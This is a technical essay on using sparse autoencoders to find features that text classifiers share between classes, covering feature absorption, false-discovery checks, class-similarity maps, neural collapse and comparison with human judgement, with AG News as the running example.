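With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the expected total activation falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. An SAE trained to keep total activation low will therefore tend towards full absorption. TopK-style SAEs have no penalty on total activation, but absorption appeared in them too, because it frees one of their limited active features for something else.

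Absorption could hide sharing in AG News. In the earlier example, the company-and-product feature fires on 510 Business, 450 Sci/Tech and 40 World articles. Perhaps 400 of the Sci/Tech articles are about more specific topics, such as the launch of a games console, that have their own features. If those features absorb the company-and-product feature, it will fire on only 50 Sci/Tech articles. Business would then make up 85% of its activating articles and Sci/Tech 8%, so it would look specific to Business. Ablation would not correct the mistake, because removing a feature has no effect on articles where it is already inactive. For the console articles, the shared evidence would now be part of the console feature's direction.

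Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it.

Ordinary splitting is easier to notice than absorption. One SAE had separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", and both were easy to identify. An absorbed feature still appears to have its general meaning, but it has exceptions that a list of top examples won't show. To look for these exceptions, one can train a probe for the general property and read the articles that the probe detects but the feature misses. If most of those articles are from one class, absorption may be hiding a shared feature.

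### What the training rewards

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to find features that matter for classification, and its two additions to the training loss both affect sharing. One is a target of at most 10% for each feature's activation rate. If a feature fires on a fraction $a$ of Business articles and a fraction $b$ of Sci/Tech articles, and each class makes up 25% of the data, the target requires

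$$0.25a + 0.25b \le 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad a + b \le 0.4$$

A feature that fires on more than half of each class cannot meet the target, because $a + b$ would be above 1. It can fire on at most 20% of each class if it fires equally often on both, or on up to 40% of one class if it never fires on the other.

The limit is enforced only by a penalty, but it is effective. Across seven models, the average activation rate was 8% to 10%, compared with 18% to 45% for an ordinary TopK SAE.

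The limit rules out broad shared features, but a narrow one that fires on 10% of each class would easily meet it. The other addition, the joint classifier, discourages narrow shared features as well. Without a limit, a feature that fires on all Business and Sci/Tech articles is more informative about the class than one that fires on all Business articles. But when a feature can fire on only 10% of articles, it gives 0.23 bits of information if they are all Business and 0.11 if they are half Business and half Sci/Tech. Together, the two additions favour class-specific features.

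ClassifSAE favors class-specific features, so finding mostly such features with it is weak evidence that a model keeps its classes apart. A feature that clearly supports two classes despite this pressure would be better evidence of sharing than the same feature from an ordinary SAE.

An ordinary SAE is not a neutral standard either. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that some of its features fire so widely because it is trained repeatedly on the same small set of texts. A fairer test would train SAEs with limits of, say, 10%, 30% and 60%, each with and without the joint classifier, and check which shared features remain.

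### Sharing by chance

With 6,144 features, some will seem associated with two classes by coincidence. If each irrelevant feature had a 0.5% chance of passing the test for sharing, there could be about 30 false discoveries.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a method from statistics to limit such mistakes. It compares each feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but was generated without looking at the labels. The procedure has four steps:

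1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Train one classifier on the features and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the absolute weight of the knockoff from that of the original to get $W_j$.
4. Keep the features for which $W_j$ is at least $\tau$.

Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$, among the absolute values of the scores, that satisfies

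$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\, N_+(t)$$

Here $q$ is the acceptable proportion of false discoveries. For an irrelevant feature, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar tried this on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed with $q$ set to 10%. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored as far below zero as the passing threshold is above it.

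Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no relevant information goes too far, because a feature can go unselected when the sample is too small or when a correlated feature takes its place in the classifier. He also describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but some irrelevant features should get such scores by chance. The 10% limit on false discoveries applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share among these 129 features could be higher. The limit also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly describes features that are often exactly zero, and he used a single random seed. The analysis also left out more than 98% of the SAE's 32,768 features.

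Running the method once for Business against the rest and once for Sci/Tech against the rest, then keeping the features on both lists, can produce a higher proportion of errors than either list has. If each list has 100 features, ten of them false, and the lists share 20, all 20 could be wrong about one of the two classes. The signs of the weights also matter, because $W_j$ does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

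A simpler check is to shuffle the labels among the articles many times, repeat the whole ranking each time, and count how many features pass as shared. If 60 features pass with the real labels and an average of six pass with shuffled ones, chance could explain about a tenth of the 60. This check doesn't account for features that really belong to Business but appear linked to Sci/Tech by chance. To estimate how many there are, one can keep the Business labels fixed and shuffle only the labels of the other three classes.

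Neither method accounts for differences between SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a close match in the other SAE, which left almost 370 of 6,144 without one. In Chanin's audit, each of three training seeds gave a different best SAE design on several tests. It makes sense to train at least three SAEs with different seeds and give more weight to shared features that appear in all of them.

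### Checking against known features

The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so no one can be certain whether an SAE has missed one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial hidden states made up of 16,384 known features. Each state has 768 dimensions, as in BERT's base version, and about 34 active features. Chanin later used the same data in his audit.

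Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can be active only if the one above it is, and at most one of the four features under the same parent can be active at a time. The remaining 5,504 are outside the trees. Features are also weakly correlated, and some are much more common than others.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE feature to the known feature with the most similar direction. They measure the SAE feature's precision (how often the known feature is present when the SAE feature fires) and recall (how often the SAE feature fires when the known feature is present). In a study of sharing, low precision could make a feature look shared when it isn't, and low recall could hide one of the classes that use it. Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision, so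 no setting avoided both risks.

The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with the correct answers. Matryoshka SAEs train each nested subset of their features to reconstruct the hidden state on its own. All the SAEs had 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the data has, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well.

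One could use the trees to directly test how well SAEs recover class-shared features. If A and B are two features under the same parent, two features below each can serve as four classes, because no two of the four can be active together. A is then known to be shared by exactly two classes, and B by the other two. One could train SAEs of different sizes and check how often they find A, whether it fires on both of its classes, and whether a lower feature has absorbed it.

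An SAE that succeeds on such data could still fail on BERT. The artificial features are all fixed directions, and no one knows how closely their frequencies and correlations resemble those of features in a language model. Failure would be more informative, because the data meet the assumptions SAEs are based on.

### What to report

A report of feature sharing should state:

- the layer and token positions, the size of the SAE, and how many features can be active at once;
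- whether the training used labels or limited activation rates;
- the measure of sharing, including any threshold and the length of the ranking;
- how many features are shared at each SAE size, and how many of them reappear with other seeds;
- how many pass as shared when the labels are shuffled;
- for features said to be class-specific, whether a probe finds the same property in articles from other classes where the feature is silent.

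## What shared features say about how classes are organised

One shared feature links two classes. A table of the effects of many features, with a column for each class, can show how a classifier arranges all its classes. Two classes are similar if mostly the same features count for and against them.

### A similarity map

Take a feature's contribution to each class at a typical activation and subtract the mean over the classes, which gives one row of the table. The similarity of classes $c$ and $c'$ is the cosine of the angle between their columns:

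$$S_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_j \Delta'_{j,c}\,\Delta'_{j,c'}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\Delta'_{j,c})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\Delta'_{j,c'})^2}}$$

This table has the company-and-product feature and three invented class-specific ones:

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match reports | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Diplomacy | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Company earnings | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Company and product | −0.7 | −1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

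Without the last row, the Business column is (−1, −1, 3) and the Sci/Tech column is (−1, −1, −1). Their dot product is −1 and their lengths are √11 and √3, so the cosine is −0.17. The shared feature adds 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 to the dot product and raises the cosine to 0.06. It also changes every other pair:

| Pair | Without the shared feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Sci/Tech | −0.17 | 0.06 |
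| World and Sci/Tech | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Sports and Sci/Tech | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| World and Sports | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| World and Business | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| Sports and Business | −0.45 | −0.54 |

World and Sports become more similar too, because the feature counts against both.

Most of the values are negative because each row adds up to zero. Four equally different classes would have a cosine of −1/3 for every pair, so the baseline is −1/3 rather than 0. Before the shared feature is added, Sci/Tech's pairs are above this baseline only because the table has no feature specific to Sci/Tech. With a processor-speed feature that scores 3 for Sci/Tech and −1 elsewhere, all six pairs start at −0.33, and the shared feature raises Business and Sci/Tech to −0.19. World and Sports are then almost as similar, at −0.21. A map based on a handful of features can therefore be misleading, and including every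 feature that passes a minimum activation rate is safer.

Subtracting the mean is essential. Suppose each class-specific feature adds 4 to its own class's logit and nothing to the others, which gives the same relative effects as above, and a very common feature adds 10 to all four logits. The raw effects for World and Sports would then have a cosine of 0.86 because of the common feature, even though it has no influence on any prediction.

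Feature splitting also distorts the cosine similarities between classes. If a larger SAE replaced the company-and-product feature with three features that have the same effects, the cosine between Business and Sci/Tech would rise from 0.06 to 0.32, even though the classifier had not changed. Multiplying each feature's row by the square root of its activation rate corrects this if each article activates only one of the three features.

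When the SAE's features feed straight into the output layer, the cosines between the classes' mean-centred weight vectors give a simpler map that needs no SAE. But this map gives equal importance to every direction in the hidden state, including those that hardly vary between articles, and it can't show which features make two classes similar.

Le Bail and colleagues project the hidden states of a Llama model onto the two directions with the most variance, then plot the SAE concepts and a prototype for each of the four AG News classes. Concepts mostly lie near the prototype of the class they are most associated with. Two classes may look close only because of the projection, since four points cannot all be equally distant from one another in two dimensions.

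### Similarity and errors

If the map reflects how the classifier works, we might expect the classifier to confuse similar classes most often. The 2022 study of BERT's mistakes on AG News found the most confusion between Business and Sci/Tech, the most similar pair in the invented example. Even if a map of the real classifier also showed them as the most similar pair, this would be weak evidence. AG News has only six pairs of classes, so the same pair would rank first for both similarity and confusion one time in six by chance. DBpedia would allow a much better test because it has 14 classes and 91 pairs.

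Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature from their AG News SAE that is associated with the model misclassifying Sci/Tech articles as Business. SAEfarer ranks features by such errors. It also compares the model's predictions on a feature's articles with its predictions on the whole dataset, so a user can see whether the error is more common in those articles.

The association alone doesn't show whether Business and Sci/Tech share the feature. It could be like the company-and-product feature, which is active where the two classes are hard to tell apart. It could also be a Business feature that is active on some Sci/Tech articles. Consider an article labelled Sci/Tech that activates three features:

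| Logits | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 0 | −1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | Business |
| Without company and product | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Business |
| Without company earnings | 0 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Sci/Tech |

The third feature, processor speeds, adds 1 to Sci/Tech. Removing company earnings corrects the mistake, but removing the shared feature does not. In general, a feature that supports both classes about equally barely changes the difference between their logits, so removing it is unlikely to correct a mistake. Such a feature can indicate that a mistake is likely without causing it.

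Classes can also share many features without being confused, as long as other features separate them. When the separating features are missing from an input, the classifier can confuse the classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues' image classifier QPM tells Rottweilers and Dobermans apart only by the head, and it classified a Doberman whose head was not visible as a Rottweiler.

A model can also confuse two classes that don't share features. One of the six strongest activations that Kerrigan and colleagues show for their nuclear weapons feature is on an article labelled Business that the model classified as World. The snippet says that someone is "using 'em as weapons", which sounds figurative. If the feature caused this error, then a World feature responded to the wrong sense of a word, which doesn't require Business to share anything with World. Similarly, Le Bail and colleagues' model classified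 the basketball article as World, apparently because of a news agency's mark.

Finally, cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a similarity map cannot predict which of two classes is more often mistaken for the other. In the 2022 study, for example, BERT labelled Business articles as Sci/Tech more often than the reverse.

### Differences between layers

So far the map has described one layer. Features in other layers may divide the classes differently, and fine-tuning doesn't change all layers equally.

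In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. They collected the vector of each word occurrence in the training texts and grouped these vectors into 600 clusters per layer. They counted a cluster as tied to a label if at least 95% of its words came from sentences with that label. They left out clusters with five or fewer different words.

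Many of the original model's clusters remained in the lower layers after fine-tuning. Fewer remained in the higher layers, and none near the top. Clusters that matched a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs, also shifted towards the lower layers. In BERT fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, they made up less than 5% of the clusters in the final layers.

In their place, clusters tied to positive or negative sentiment, which the original models did not have, appeared in the upper layers. Results for hate speech were similar. In ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, label-tied clusters appeared from the third layer onwards.

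Durrani and colleagues also tested whether these clusters affect the classifier's predictions by putting a single word from a label-tied cluster in front of a sentence. Words from the five most effective clusters of a layer flipped 41–45% of BERT's sentiment predictions. For hate speech, words from toxic clusters made ALBERT classify up to 91.5% of non-toxic sentences as toxic, but words from non-toxic clusters never had the opposite effect. A cluster tied to a label therefore doesn't necessarily have much influence on predictions.

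Both tasks had two labels, so a cluster could only be tied to one label or neutral. On AG News, a cluster with half its words from Business articles and half from Sci/Tech would count as neutral, just like a cluster of commas. The obvious fix is to check whether at least 95% of a cluster's words come from any two classes. Small clusters would need extra care, because a cluster of six words drawn from random articles would pass for at least one of the six class pairs about 9% of the time.

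Durrani and colleagues found no label-tied clusters on MNLI, a three-class task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, and clusters of single words may be unable to capture this, so the result doesn't show that the model's features are shared between classes.

A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech is a better multi-class example. Up to 84% of its clusters matched a single part of speech, compared with at most 23% before fine-tuning. The upper layers can therefore become highly class-specific even with many classes, though it is much easier to tell a word's part of speech from the word itself than to tell an article's topic from one of its words.

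More recently, Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE on AG News separately for each layer of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Concepts from later layers preserved the model's predictions better and mostly had more coherent meanings, though coherence also rose slightly in the earliest layers. Le Bail and colleagues did not compare how many concepts the classes share at each layer, which they could easily measure from the class scores in the same experiment.

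Whether sharing is greatest at the bottom of the network depends on what the classes share. A feature for past-tense verbs is useful for all four news classes, so it doesn't show which of them are alike. For images, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found in *Hypernym Bias* that lower layers were worse than upper layers at recognising both broad categories, such as animals, and narrow ones. Features that Business and Sci/Tech share with each other but not with World and Sports may therefore be most common in the middle or upper layers.

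### The argument from neural collapse

At the top of the network, there is a theoretical reason to expect no similarities at all. When image classifiers continue training long after they have classified every training example correctly, their final hidden states tend towards a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe its four properties:

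- the hidden states of each class shrink towards the class average;
- the class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart;
- each class's row of output weights lines up with its class average;
- the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

The second property determines the cosine between any two classes. If $C$ vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine $s$, the squared length of their sum is

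$$0 = C + C(C-1)\,s, \quad \text{so} \quad s = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For AG News this is −1/3, the value for four equally different classes. Since the output weights line up with the averages, a map based on the weights would also place the classes equally far apart, with Business no closer to Sci/Tech than to Sports.

Classes can still share features when the map is flat. Suppose there are four classes and six features, one for each pair of classes, and each feature scores 1 for its own pair and −1 for the other two classes. Every feature favours two classes, so every class relies entirely on shared features. For any two classes, two of the features have effects with the same sign and four have effects with opposite signs. The dot product is therefore −2, each column has a squared length of 6, and the cosine is −1/3 for every pair. Four class-specific features of equal strength produce exactly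 the same map. Neural collapse would remove the differences in similarity between pairs, but the underlying features could still be either shared or class-specific.

Wu and Papyan list four conditions for expecting neural collapse. The number of classes must be at most one more than the number of dimensions, the classes must be equally common, nearly identical texts must have the same label, and training must continue past zero error. A BERT model fine-tuned on AG News easily meets the first two, but borderline articles probably violate the third.

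The fourth usually fails in practice. Le Bail and colleagues trained their BERT model on 120,000 articles, one pass through the dataset, and their GPT-J model on only 10,000. Both reached about 93% accuracy on the test set, but neither was trained for nearly long enough to produce neural collapse.

### What survives

Hidden states that appear to have collapsed can still differ in small ways that carry information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the five labels. Its final hidden states formed five tight clusters, as expected under neural collapse. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, one per original class, which remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

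Yang and colleagues then split each of the five groups in two with a clustering algorithm and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. It classified over 93% of test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on the original labels. The researchers knew how many classes to look for and matched clusters to classes in the most favourable way, but this can't account for the high score.

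This experiment is about differences within a class, but another of their experiments is more relevant to similarity between classes. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, giving ten pairs of labels that each described the same kind of object. At the end of training, the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less so than earlier in training. Classes with similar content can therefore stay somewhat closer together even when the training labels push them apart.

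Similar subclasses also tend to stay mixed. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 natural groups of classes, it did not separate bicycles from motorcycles, but it did separate both from buses and trains. One could use this to measure class similarity in a news classifier by merging two AG News classes, fine-tuning BERT on the resulting three labels, and checking how well clustering recovers the original two. If the model represents Business more like Sci/Tech than like Sports, Business and Sci/Tech should be harder to recover than Business and Sports.

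The results may not transfer to BERT. Yang and colleagues studied image networks and saw the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. The strength of the structure also depended on the training settings.

Similarities between classes may be easier to see earlier in training. Malashin and colleagues grouped the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into artefacts, animals and everything else. A ResNet-50 network reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups in 6 passes through the data, compared with 64 for random groups of the same sizes. They also compared distances between classes in the network with distances in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. The decline is consistent with a gradual move towards neural collapse.

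Malashin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the 14 classes of DBpedia, which they sorted into five broader groups. The model chose a class from the wrong group for 0.37% of texts, compared with 0.48% for random groups. The difference appeared early in training, as it did with images. It is small and concerns errors rather than features, but this is one of the few direct tests on a text classifier with more than two classes. For AG News, the similarity map would be worth calculating at several points during fine-tuning instead of only at the end.

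Language models depart further from the ideal conditions during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on simple stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, each of which acts as a class. The widest models had 1,024 dimensions, far too few for all the classes to be equally distant from one another. Some tokens were much more common than others, and the same words could have different continuations. Over half the stories began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma.

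Wider models came closer to neural collapse in some respects, and the average cosine between classes fell to about 0.001. However, the cosine varied more between pairs of classes, which suggests that the remaining similarity became concentrated in certain pairs. The output weights also did not align with the class averages. In a model like this, a map based on the weights could differ from one based on the averages, so calculating both is worthwhile.

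These findings are about tokens and pretraining, so they are weak evidence about the final layer of a classifier with four balanced classes. They are more relevant to the features BERT already has when fine-tuning begins. Business and Sci/Tech may share some of these features simply because people use similar words to write about both topics.

On balance, neural collapse is a good reason to distrust a flat map of the last layer, especially after long training. But most text classifiers are fine-tuned only briefly, and neural collapse doesn't give good reason to expect a flat map in those cases.

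### Comparing the map with human judgement

A similarity map might also reflect quirks of the classifier rather than real similarities. QPM, with its five features per class, allows a test of this. People had annotated its bird photographs for 312 attributes, such as the colour of the eye. For the 25 pairs of species with the most similar annotations, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated

$$\text{structural grounding} = \frac{\sum \text{similarity of the pair in the model}}{\sum \text{similarity of the pair according to people}}$$

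where both sums run over these 25 pairs. Similarity in the model is the cosine between the two classes' output weights. For QPM, this is simply the number of shared features divided by five.

In Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, a newer version reaches a much higher score. The table gives structural grounding as a percentage:

| Model | Structural grounding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
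| PIP-Net | 6.7 | 82.0% |
| Q-SENN | 23.4 | 84.7% |
| SLDD-Model | 29.2 | 84.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 34.0 | 86.6% |
| QPM | 47.9 | 85.1% |
| CHiQPM | 75.0 | 85.3% |

PIP-Net's features are mostly class-specific, so even very similar birds share few of them. Q-SENN and SLDD-Model do share features, building all their classes from 50 features with about five per class, but they score lower than the ordinary network. The differences seem to depend on which classes share a feature, not just on whether features are shared. QPM assigns features in a way that favours sharing between similar classes.

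CHiQPM's score of 75.0 calls for more caution because its design forces some of the similarity. It finds the pairs of classes that are most alike in an ordinary trained network and requires the two classes in most of these pairs to share all but one of their features. With 200 species, the standard setting selects 100 pairs. The high score therefore doesn't show that a network without this requirement would share features to the same extent.

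It does suggest that the pairs the network treats as similar are often pairs that people find similar. CHiQPM identifies similar pairs from correlations between features and classes, while the ordinary network's score of 34.0 is based on its output weights. The correlations may have captured similarities that the weights only partly reflect. For a text classifier, this is another reason to compare maps based on activations with maps based on effects.

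Structural grounding is also an incomplete measure because it only covers pairs of classes that people consider alike. A model in which every two classes shared four of their five features would score at least 80, however different the classes were. Comparing all 19,900 pairs of species, as Malashin and colleagues did for ImageNet classes with WordNet, would penalise false similarities too.

Norrenbrock and colleagues use shared features in CHiQPM to predict a set of similar classes when the evidence doesn't single one out. In one photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the bird's red eye was too pale to activate the feature that distinguishes it from similar species. There was still good evidence for a black bird, so the model returned a set of black birds that included the right answer. A news classifier could similarly answer "Business or Sci/Tech" when only the company-and-product feature is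 strongly active.

Testing whether the similarities a text classifier finds between classes match human judgement would require people to rate how alike the classes are. AG News has too few classes for this test to be very informative. The DBpedia ontology already provides broader groups for 14 classes, so one could check whether classes in the same group have more similar columns in the feature table.

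### Sharing, similarity and entanglement

Three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that Business and Sci/Tech share a feature, that the model represents them as similar, and that the model can't separate them.

Features that rank high for two classes under a signed measure, relative to the mean over all classes, are enough to show that the classes share features. The usual checks are to shuffle the labels, train SAEs with other seeds and, if the claim is about a shared meaning, read the activating texts. The classes don't have to be similar overall, since the company-and-product feature might be the only one they share, while hundreds of others separate them.

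Whether two classes are similar depends on all their features together and on how the pair compares with other pairs. Business and Sci/Tech count as similar only if the cosine between them is clearly higher than for other pairs, and the difference should persist across SAE sizes, seeds and ways of weighting the features. The claim should also include the layer and the stage of training. In the example with one feature for each pair of classes, every class shares a feature with every other, but no pair is more similar than the rest.

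Showing that two classes are entangled requires an intervention, such as the removals behind a TPP table, preferably measured on the classifier's own predictions instead of probes. Removing features chosen for the first class must damage the second class more than removing random features does. Even then, a better choice of features might have damaged only the first class. Since entanglement means that the evidence for the two classes cannot be changed separately, the test should include several ways of selecting features, and partial reductions as well as complete removal.

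Entanglement can also be one-way. In the table of four features at the start of this section, only the company and product feature favours Sci/Tech, and it also supports Business, so removing the evidence for Sci/Tech weakens Business too. But removing the company earnings feature, the strongest evidence for Business, does not weaken Sci/Tech.
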